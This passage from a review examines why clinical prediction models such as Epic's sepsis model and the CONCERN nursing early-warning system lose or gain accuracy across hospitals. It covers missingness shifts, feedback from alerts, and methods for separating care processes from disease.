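In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which replaced logistic regression with boosted decision trees and the old label with Sepsis-3. Health systems can now refit the model on their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one. As Dutta and colleagues note, the new version's inputs still include medications given, procedures and nursing assessments, so it can still learn from what staff do.

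Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had refitted it. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one.

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
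| AUROC, predictions before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, predictions before first antibiotic, lactate or culture order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

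The second row shows the most encouraging result. Excluding predictions made after the first sign of suspicion removed most of the old version's apparent skill at Michigan, but it reduced the new version's performance by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Epic changed the algorithm, the label and the fitting together, so we can't tell which change produced the improvement. The comparison also favours the new version, because the researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria that Epic trained it on. Every site had refitted the model, so the study doesn't show how well it transfers without refitting.

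The last row shows the effect of local routine most directly. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no count. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Wong, Currey and colleagues attribute such differences to how quickly hospitals can draw and run the test. Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 was therefore calculated without almost a third of its sepsis cases, for which the model had no usable score in time.

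The sites also still differed widely after refitting. A score of 20 would count as high risk at Michigan but not at the other three sites. The model performed worst at the two academic referral centres, where sepsis was more common and tended to begin later in the stay. The nine-hospital network showed a similar pattern, which again suggests that differences between patients are one cause.

Dutta and colleagues refitted the new version on about 250,000 local encounters and ran it at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in New England. Staff never saw the scores, so alerts could not have influenced the orders. For Sepsis-3, counting only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic did not lower the AUROC. Counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision (the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, averaged over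 thresholds) rose at the same time, which suggests that the group of patients had changed too. The drop in AUROC may therefore reflect both the model's reliance on lactate orders and patients who were harder to tell apart.

Even a correct warning may come late. The median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that onset. Recognising sepsis in a case description is easier than noticing it on a busy ward, so the 7.0 hours probably overstates how early clinicians act in practice. But it suggests that a model can warn before a patient meets the formal definition without giving an attentive doctor any new information.

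### CONCERN

Some developers deliberately use staff behaviour to make predictions. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) is an early warning system that looks for signs in nurses' charting that a patient may be about to deteriorate. Nurses watch patients continuously and note their worries throughout the record, for instance in comments next to vital signs, but other staff rarely read these notes. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* compares this with paper charts, where a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. CONCERN's developers looked for electronic equivalents of these signals, checked which ones predicted patient outcomes, and displayed the result to the whole care team.

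*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a cluster randomized trial, which assigns whole hospital units, instead of individual patients, to use the warning system or carry on as usual. This design suits a warning that a whole team sees, because staff can't easily ignore it for half of their patients.

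The trial ran for a year in 74 units at two health systems, in Boston and New York, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Among 60,893 hospital stays, patients in units with CONCERN had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). These patients also had stays about 11% shorter and were about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which may mean that staff moved patients sooner in response to the warnings.

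CONCERN and the first version of Epic's model both draw on what staff already suspect, so this result probably differs from the Michigan results because of who receives the information. The Epic model often returned a suspicion to the doctor who had already ordered tests because of it. CONCERN passes a nurse's worry on to doctors who might not have heard about it.

The trial is much stronger evidence of benefit than any AUROC, but it did not test transfer. It compared units within the same health systems, where the warning system's developers also worked, so it does not show whether a version fitted to Boston nurses' charting would work unchanged in New York, or whether each new hospital would need its own. To find out, researchers would have to run an imported version and a locally fitted one on the same patients. The trial also tested the warning together with its display, so part of the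 benefit might come from prompting the team to talk, and a cruder score might have achieved some of it.

Nurses may also chart differently once they know that extra entries raise a patient's score, a feedback loop that Groenwold calls the curse of knowing. A nurse who wants a doctor's attention might chart more often, which would strengthen the signal, while a unit that finds the alerts tiresome might chart less, which would weaken it.

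### How alerts change the later data

Researchers have measured part of this loop for sepsis alerts. Lactate testing rose at the hospital that replaced manual sepsis screening with electronic screening, although the change was part of a wider programme. A randomized project by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) gives better evidence. Emergency department patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw an early warning flag for them. However, Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues, who found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with Epic's model.

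Faster antibiotics can also change the recorded onset of sepsis, as later sampling did at Beth Israel Deaconess. If an alert leads clinicians to give antibiotics 40 minutes earlier, the recorded onset can also become 40 minutes earlier, and the alert will then seem to have given less warning than it did.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have sepsis. The alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 100 of the other 800, and 30 of these have failing organs for reasons other than infection. Under Sepsis-3, these 30 count as sepsis cases, so the share of correct alerts rises from 20% to 23%, although the model has not improved.

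Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. To check, they compared sepsis rates before and after the new version went live and found no significant difference at any site. This is only partly reassuring. Every site had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing one alert with another, not of introducing alerts. The sepsis rate could also have stayed stable even if the timing of orders, or which patients received them, had changed.

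None of these studies measured how much accuracy a model loses, or seems to gain, because its alerts change what staff order. A hospital could measure this by showing alerts in randomly chosen units, running the same model silently in the rest, and comparing the orders and AUROC. The CONCERN trial randomized units in this way, and Mass General Brigham stored scores without displaying them in its silent test.

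## Methods for separating care processes from disease

A hospital can often recover part of a model's lost accuracy by recalibrating, retraining or fine-tuning it, and sometimes by ignoring its missingness flags after training. The first three methods adjust the model to every local difference at once, while ignoring the flags discards the information in them. Other methods try to separate the effects of local care on the record from the effects of illness, so that a new hospital would need to change only the parts of the model that depend on its own routines.

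### A process model and a disease model

Lasko and colleagues propose dividing a prediction model into two models used in sequence. A local process model takes in a patient's record, including which entries are blank, and estimates the causes and effects of disease in the patient's body. A shared disease model then predicts the outcome from those estimates alone, and researchers could train it on estimates pooled from many sites.

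The invented lactate example shows how this might work. At Hospital A, which tests mostly on suspicion, 57.1% of patients with a lactate order are severely ill, compared with 11.7% at Hospital B, which tests mostly by routine. Suppose that 40% of severely ill patients and 2% of the others die at either hospital. The disease model contains only these two death rates, and each process model supplies the local chance of severe illness. The risk of death for a patient with an order is then:

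Hospital A: 0.571 × 40% + 0.429 × 2% = 23.7%

Hospital B: 0.117 × 40% + 0.883 × 2% = 6.4%

Lasko and colleagues go further and want the process model to produce point estimates (single best values) accurate enough that knowing the hospital adds nothing to the prediction. A lactate order alone is far too little evidence for this. The best single guess for a patient with an order is "severely ill" at Hospital A and "not severely ill" at Hospital B. The disease model would therefore predict a risk of 40% at A and 2% at B, and both predictions would be wrong. Lasko and colleagues expect a record with enough variables to make the estimates acceptably accurate.

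Lasko and colleagues also consider the objection that if each hospital has to refit the process model, it could simply retrain everything. A single model could take the name of the hospital as an input and continue training whenever a new hospital joins. They concede that such approaches can work well, and recall de Dombal's observation that probabilities pooled from all sites did much better than probabilities borrowed from another site, and almost as well as a site's own. Their main argument for separating the disease and process models is that it would produce useful knowledge: a disease model that hospitals can share, and process models that show how care differs between them. A hospital that only wants accurate predictions may not find this persuasive, but the separation could also reduce the number of labelled cases it needs.

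### Retinal scans from a new machine

The best evidence for this comes from eye scans. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system reads optical coherence tomography scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina.

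A segmentation network turns the scan into a map of 15 classes, such as healthy layers, abnormal tissue and image artefacts. It learned from 877 scans in which people had marked the tissue by hand, usually in about three of each scan's 128 slices. A classification network uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. De Fauw and colleagues trained the classification network on 14,884 scans of patients for whom they knew the right decision, then tested the system on scans from other manufacturers' machines.

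| Scanner | Test set | Wrong referrals, original system | Hand-marked scans added | Wrong referrals after retraining the segmentation network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original type | 997 patients | 5.5% | – | – |
| Second type | 116 patients | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Third type | 61 scans | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

On scans from the second type of scanner, the original segmentation network mistook unfamiliar textures for extra layers of the retina. After De Fauw and colleagues retrained it on old and new scans together, the classification network worked again without any change. The system then made 4 errors in 116 patients (3.4%), but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so we can't conclude that it did better on the second type than on the first. On the third type, errors fell from 10 to 6, which could easily be chance.

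Splitting the system in two did not reduce accuracy on the original scanner, where a single network that predicted referrals directly from scans also had an error rate of 5.5%. Adapting a single network to a new machine would normally require scans from that machine with known referral decisions. The two-part system needed only 152 scans with the tissue marked by hand, and no referral decisions.

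All the scans came from sites run by one hospital trust, with the same referral options. De Fauw and colleagues therefore tested the split against a change of scanner, which altered how the retina looked in the data, but not against a change in which patients got scanned.

### Why this is harder for health records

Specialists already knew which retinal structures mattered and could draw them. Nobody has an equivalent list for the hidden state of a hospital patient, and an annotator reading a chart can't mark how well blood was reaching the organs at 3 a.m. if nobody measured it. A retinal scan also covers the whole area of interest, while a health record has gaps.

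One alternative is to let an algorithm find the hidden variables. Lasko and Mesa searched a large set of health records for 2,000 underlying sources that vary independently of one another. They then trained a separate model to predict liver transplants ten years ahead from each patient's estimated sources. That model's strongest predictors matched the leading causes of liver cancer, in the right order. Strobl and Lasko later proved that, in theory, sources found this way correspond to root causes of disease.

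Lasko and colleagues call this a promising first step and say they know of no implementation of the full design. The match with known causes is encouraging, but an ordinary model might also rank well-known liver diseases highly. Care routines also leave regular patterns in the data, so a ward's admission panel could appear as one of the 2,000 sources.

A disease model moved between hospitals needs the same inputs everywhere, but two hospitals that each run the algorithm on their own records may not find the same sources. Unlabelled records may also not be enough to separate disease from care. For example, a process model fitted to the two hospital systems that Shahin and colleagues imagined could not distinguish a difference in how common sepsis is from a difference in care.

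### Correcting for changed gaps

Other methods try to correct for a missingness shift directly, without modelling the hidden state. Zhou and colleagues address records in which a blank may mean either "no" or "unknown", as when a patient was vaccinated elsewhere. Their method needs labelled records from the original hospital but only unlabelled ones from the new one.

Suppose 40% of patients at the original hospital have a vaccination on record, compared with 30% at the new one. If the true vaccination rate is the same at both, the new hospital is three quarters as likely to record a vaccination. Deleting a random quarter of the vaccination entries at the original hospital makes its records resemble the new hospital's, and researchers can train a model on the thinned data. They do not need to know the true vaccination rate, because the ratio between the two hospitals' recording rates is the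 same whether 40% of patients were vaccinated and all were recorded, or 80% were vaccinated and half the entries are missing.

Deletion can't help if the new hospital records more than the original one. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derived a formula that works whether the new hospital records more or less, by rescaling how strongly each input is associated with the outcome. In a simulation, an unadjusted linear model had an error of 1.26, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average. The adjusted model had an error of 0.19, and a model trained on the new site's own labelled data had an error of 0.18. Boosted decision trees had an error of 0.17 without any adjustment, so a flexible model may not need the correction.

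They then used linear models to predict death within 48 hours in real records from two eICU hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Tested at Hospital 1 | Tested at Hospital 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained at the test hospital | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Trained at the other hospital, no adjustment | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Same, with random deletion | 0.555 | 0.511 |
| Same, with the formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |

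Both corrections made the ranking worse in both directions. The formula also gave about three times the squared error of the unadjusted model. Zhou and colleagues think the real data probably violated their assumptions that both hospitals have the same kind of patients and that entries go missing at random.

Selective ordering badly violates the second assumption. Suppose we want to move a model from Hospital B, with 815 lactate orders per 1,000 patients, to Hospital A, with 105. The method would delete 87% of Hospital B's orders at random to match Hospital A's rate. About 12% of the patients with a remaining order would be severely ill, compared with 57% of the patients with an order at Hospital A.

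### When the best predictor stays the same

Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, ask when a correction is necessary. They build on a proof by Zhou and colleagues that the best possible prediction stays the same if, at both sites, which values are missing depends only on recorded values. They call such a missingness shift ignorable. If unrecorded information influences which values are missing at either site, the best prediction can change.

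Even an ignorable shift can hurt a model in practice, because the model has to learn a good prediction for each pattern of missing values. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, about a quadrillion. Suppose each value is independently missing 50% of the time at the training site and 25% of the time at the new site. About half of the patients at the new site would be missing 12 or fewer values, but only about 15 of every 100,000 training patients would, so the model would have had very little data for learning to predict their outcomes.

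In 2024, Rockenschaub and colleagues ran experiments on 100,000 simulated patients with 50 variables. Half of the values were missing in training, and a quarter or none were missing in testing. They repeated the experiments on real data from US birth certificates with an artificial outcome. Most methods came close to the best possible prediction when missingness stayed the same, but several got worse when it changed. One neural network, which uses the pattern of missing values repeatedly, did worse on complete data than always predicting the average. A modified version, which they call NeuMISE, held up better when fewer values were missing at the new site, but less well when more were.

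The simulations most relevant to hospitals are those in which the outcome itself determined which data were missing. A similar situation arises when doctors order blood cultures because a patient already shows signs of sepsis. In these simulations, models that used the gaps as predictors did better at the training site than a model given the complete data, but after the shift they were often worse than predicting the average. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values and doesn't use the gap itself as a predictor, did worse than these models at the training site but much better after the shift. A developer who compares models only on local data would therefore tend to choose the one most likely to fail elsewhere.

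Two other methods aim to handle any pattern of gaps at the new site. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* proposes StableMiss, which jointly learns the best predictor for every pattern and weakens the link between the gaps and the values. It assumes that each pattern has one best predictor that holds everywhere. Rockenschaub and colleagues proved that this is generally true only if the shift is ignorable or the predictor does not use the information in the gaps. *MIRRAMS* (2025) makes no assumption about why values are missing. It simulates new gaps during training, and a poorly chosen number of them can make the model worse.

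Another approach is to correct the model's stated uncertainty instead of its predictions. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, by You, Ou and Shi, reports that on GOSSIS, an intensive care dataset, standard conformal prediction sets contained the true outcome for the target 90% of patients overall but for only 82% of those with few missing values. Setting a separate threshold for each missingness group removes the error caused by pooling the groups, but not the error that arises when patients within a group differ between hospitals.

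### Leaving out what is expected to change

With causal methods, the developer states in advance which parts of care will differ between hospitals, then builds a model that does not depend on them. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, illustrate this with a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. The biological effects should be the same everywhere, but how often doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers will vary.

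An ordinary model in effect multiplies three quantities and then rescales the result:

P(cancer) × P(aspirin | cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

Graph surgery removes the part of a prediction that depends on local prescribing. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer and, among patients who take aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of the others have chest pain. Suppose also that the clinic's doctors give aspirin mainly to smokers, so that 60% of the cancer patients and 30% of the others take it. A patient there who takes aspirin and has chest pain has a 47% probability of cancer. A model trained at this clinic would also predict 47% at a clinic that prescribes aspirin regardless of smoking, where the correct figure is 31%. Graph surgery leaves out the rates of aspirin use and predicts 31% at both clinics.

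Graph surgery keeps aspirin as an explanation for why a patient might not be in pain, but ignores it as a sign of smoking. Removing aspirin from the inputs would mean removing pain as well, because pain depends on aspirin and therefore on local prescribing. The model would then predict 10% for every patient.

Graph surgery requires the developer to draw a causal diagram that includes the unrecorded variables and to mark what will vary. An algorithm then checks whether the available data are enough to calculate the terms that remain after the varying ones are removed, and the method selects the version that does best on held-out data from the training site. If the diagram is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. In simulations, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that an ordinary regression did better than graph surgery when test conditions were close to the training conditions and much worse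 when they were far from them. Their test on real data used hourly bike rentals in different seasons, not health records, and graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight comparisons.

In *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), Subbaswamy and Saria offer a partial remedy when removing unstable inputs leaves a model with too little information. If a hospital's prescribing of beta blockers makes blood pressure an unreliable sign of meningitis, the model can use an estimate of what the pressure would have been without the drug. The method requires a record of the drug and assumes that the drug's effect on blood pressure adds to the effects of other causes.

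Drawing the diagram is difficult, so *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) learns part of it from several hospitals' data. The method pools the records, adds the hospital as a variable that no other variable can cause, and uses statistical tests to find which variables are directly linked to the hospital. The developer then decides which of these links to protect the model against. Subbaswamy and Saria report that models built this way to predict patients' deaths generalized well to new settings. The tests can reveal only differences that exist among the pooled hospitals. If those hospitals use different X-ray machines but the same imaging protocol, the data can't show that a different protocol would make the model's predictions worse.

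Lasko and colleagues object to excluding unstable patterns at all. They argue that removing any information the other inputs don't duplicate should lower accuracy, and that little would remain if nearly everything in a health record depends on local practice. The lactate example shows how much accuracy can be lost. Graph surgery would estimate risk as if the hospital had tested everybody, giving any patient with a lactate above 2 a 47% chance of severe illness. The correct figure is 51% at Hospital B but 91% at Hospital A, where doctors' suspicion has already picked out the sickest patients for testing.

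How much this matters depends on what a developer excludes. In Pike's experiments, leaving out explicit observation features made predictions slightly worse in Boston and no worse on average across the eICU hospitals, so excluding only those features seems to do little harm. But Pike kept the laboratory values and vital signs, which ordering habits also affect. The objection is much stronger against a method that would remove every input with some link to the hospital.

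### Modelling visits, tests and results together

Statisticians who study how a blood test result changes over time have a related problem, because sicker patients may come in more often and have more tests. Yang and colleagues propose a model called GIVEHR that describes visits, testing decisions and results at once. Each patient has a hidden number U, which stands for lasting traits that the record omits, such as frailty. In simplified form, the model has three equations:

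visit rate = baseline rate × exp(γX + σU)

chance of a test at a visit = Φ(αX + δU)

result = trend over time + βX + θU + error

X stands for recorded facts about the patient, which can differ between the equations, and Φ converts any number into a probability. If σ and δ are both 0.5, a patient with U = 1 visits about 1.6 times as often as an otherwise identical patient with U = 0. If the patient with U = 0 has the test at 10% of visits, the patient with U = 1 has it at 22%, and so contributes about 3.6 times as many results. If θ is positive, those results are also higher, so a simple average of all results would be too high. Estimating the three equations together can correct for this.

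An earlier method, EHRJoint, also used a separate equation for each process, but it assumed that recorded facts fully explained the decision to test. In simulations, GIVEHR's estimates were approximately unbiased when its assumptions held, and less biased than the alternatives when they did not. Yang and colleagues applied GIVEHR to the All of Us data, where it substantially changed some estimates of how neighbourhood income and similar measures relate to six blood tests.

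GIVEHR estimates associations across a population, not one patient's risk, and this work doesn't include a test of a prediction model at a second hospital. One could perhaps refit the visit and testing equations at each hospital and keep the result equation, much as Lasko and colleagues would refit only the process model. But the model represents each patient with a single hidden number, U, that stays fixed, so it can't represent someone who suddenly gets worse. Yang and colleagues consider it best suited to outpatient care. The model also assumes that U accounts for every unrecorded reason for testing, which the data can't fully check.

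### Records of who did what

Most of these methods infer the care process from its results. Hospitals also have a more direct record, because their software logs nearly every action staff take in a patient's file, originally for security and legal reasons. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of an emergency physician who opens a brain scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log entry may include the time, the user and their role, the patient, the action, the item opened and the workstation.

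Eberhard and colleagues point out that the same log row belongs to the doctor's shift, the patient's course, the team's work and the stroke protocol. They propose pretraining a foundation model on these logs, then adapting it to tasks such as predicting deterioration or measuring paperwork burden. Researchers have already used logs to predict next-day discharge and physician burnout.

A log of chart activity could help show whether a test was ordered out of clinical concern or local routine. If a nurse and then a doctor opened a patient's chart several times in the ten minutes before a lactate order, somebody was probably worried. If the order appeared with a dozen others seconds after admission, it probably came from a standard order set. A model given this information might distinguish the two kinds of order without knowing which hospital they came from.

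This use is still only a possibility. Logs also reflect local software, staffing and habits, so they could give a model more ways to learn local routine. Eberhard and colleagues warn that a model that learns the names of local screens would treat them as general patterns of care. They expect the order and timing of actions, and the roles of the people who take them, to transfer better. Most studies so far have used logs from a single hospital, and Eberhard and colleagues call for a shared benchmark that covers several. They also want strict limits on using such models to judge or discipline individual staff.

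### Measuring the same things everywhere

Hospitals could instead reduce the differences at their source by agreeing on what to measure and when, as clinical trial sites do when they follow a shared protocol. If Hospitals A and B both measured lactate in every patient with pneumonia on arrival, a recorded or missing result would mean much the same at both.

Testing all patients by a common rule would be expensive and would conflict with campaigns against unnecessary tests, such as Choosing Wisely. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since many US patients with suspected sepsis still had no lactate test after the national sepsis performance measure began.

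Each hospital could more cheaply test a small random sample of the patients whom its doctors chose not to test. If lactate levels have a standard deviation of about 1 mmol/L, testing 90 of Hospital A's untested patients at random would estimate their average to within about 0.2 mmol/L. The hospital would need consent to take blood that those patients' care did not require, but analysts could then measure untested patients' lactate levels, which all the methods above have to assume or infer.
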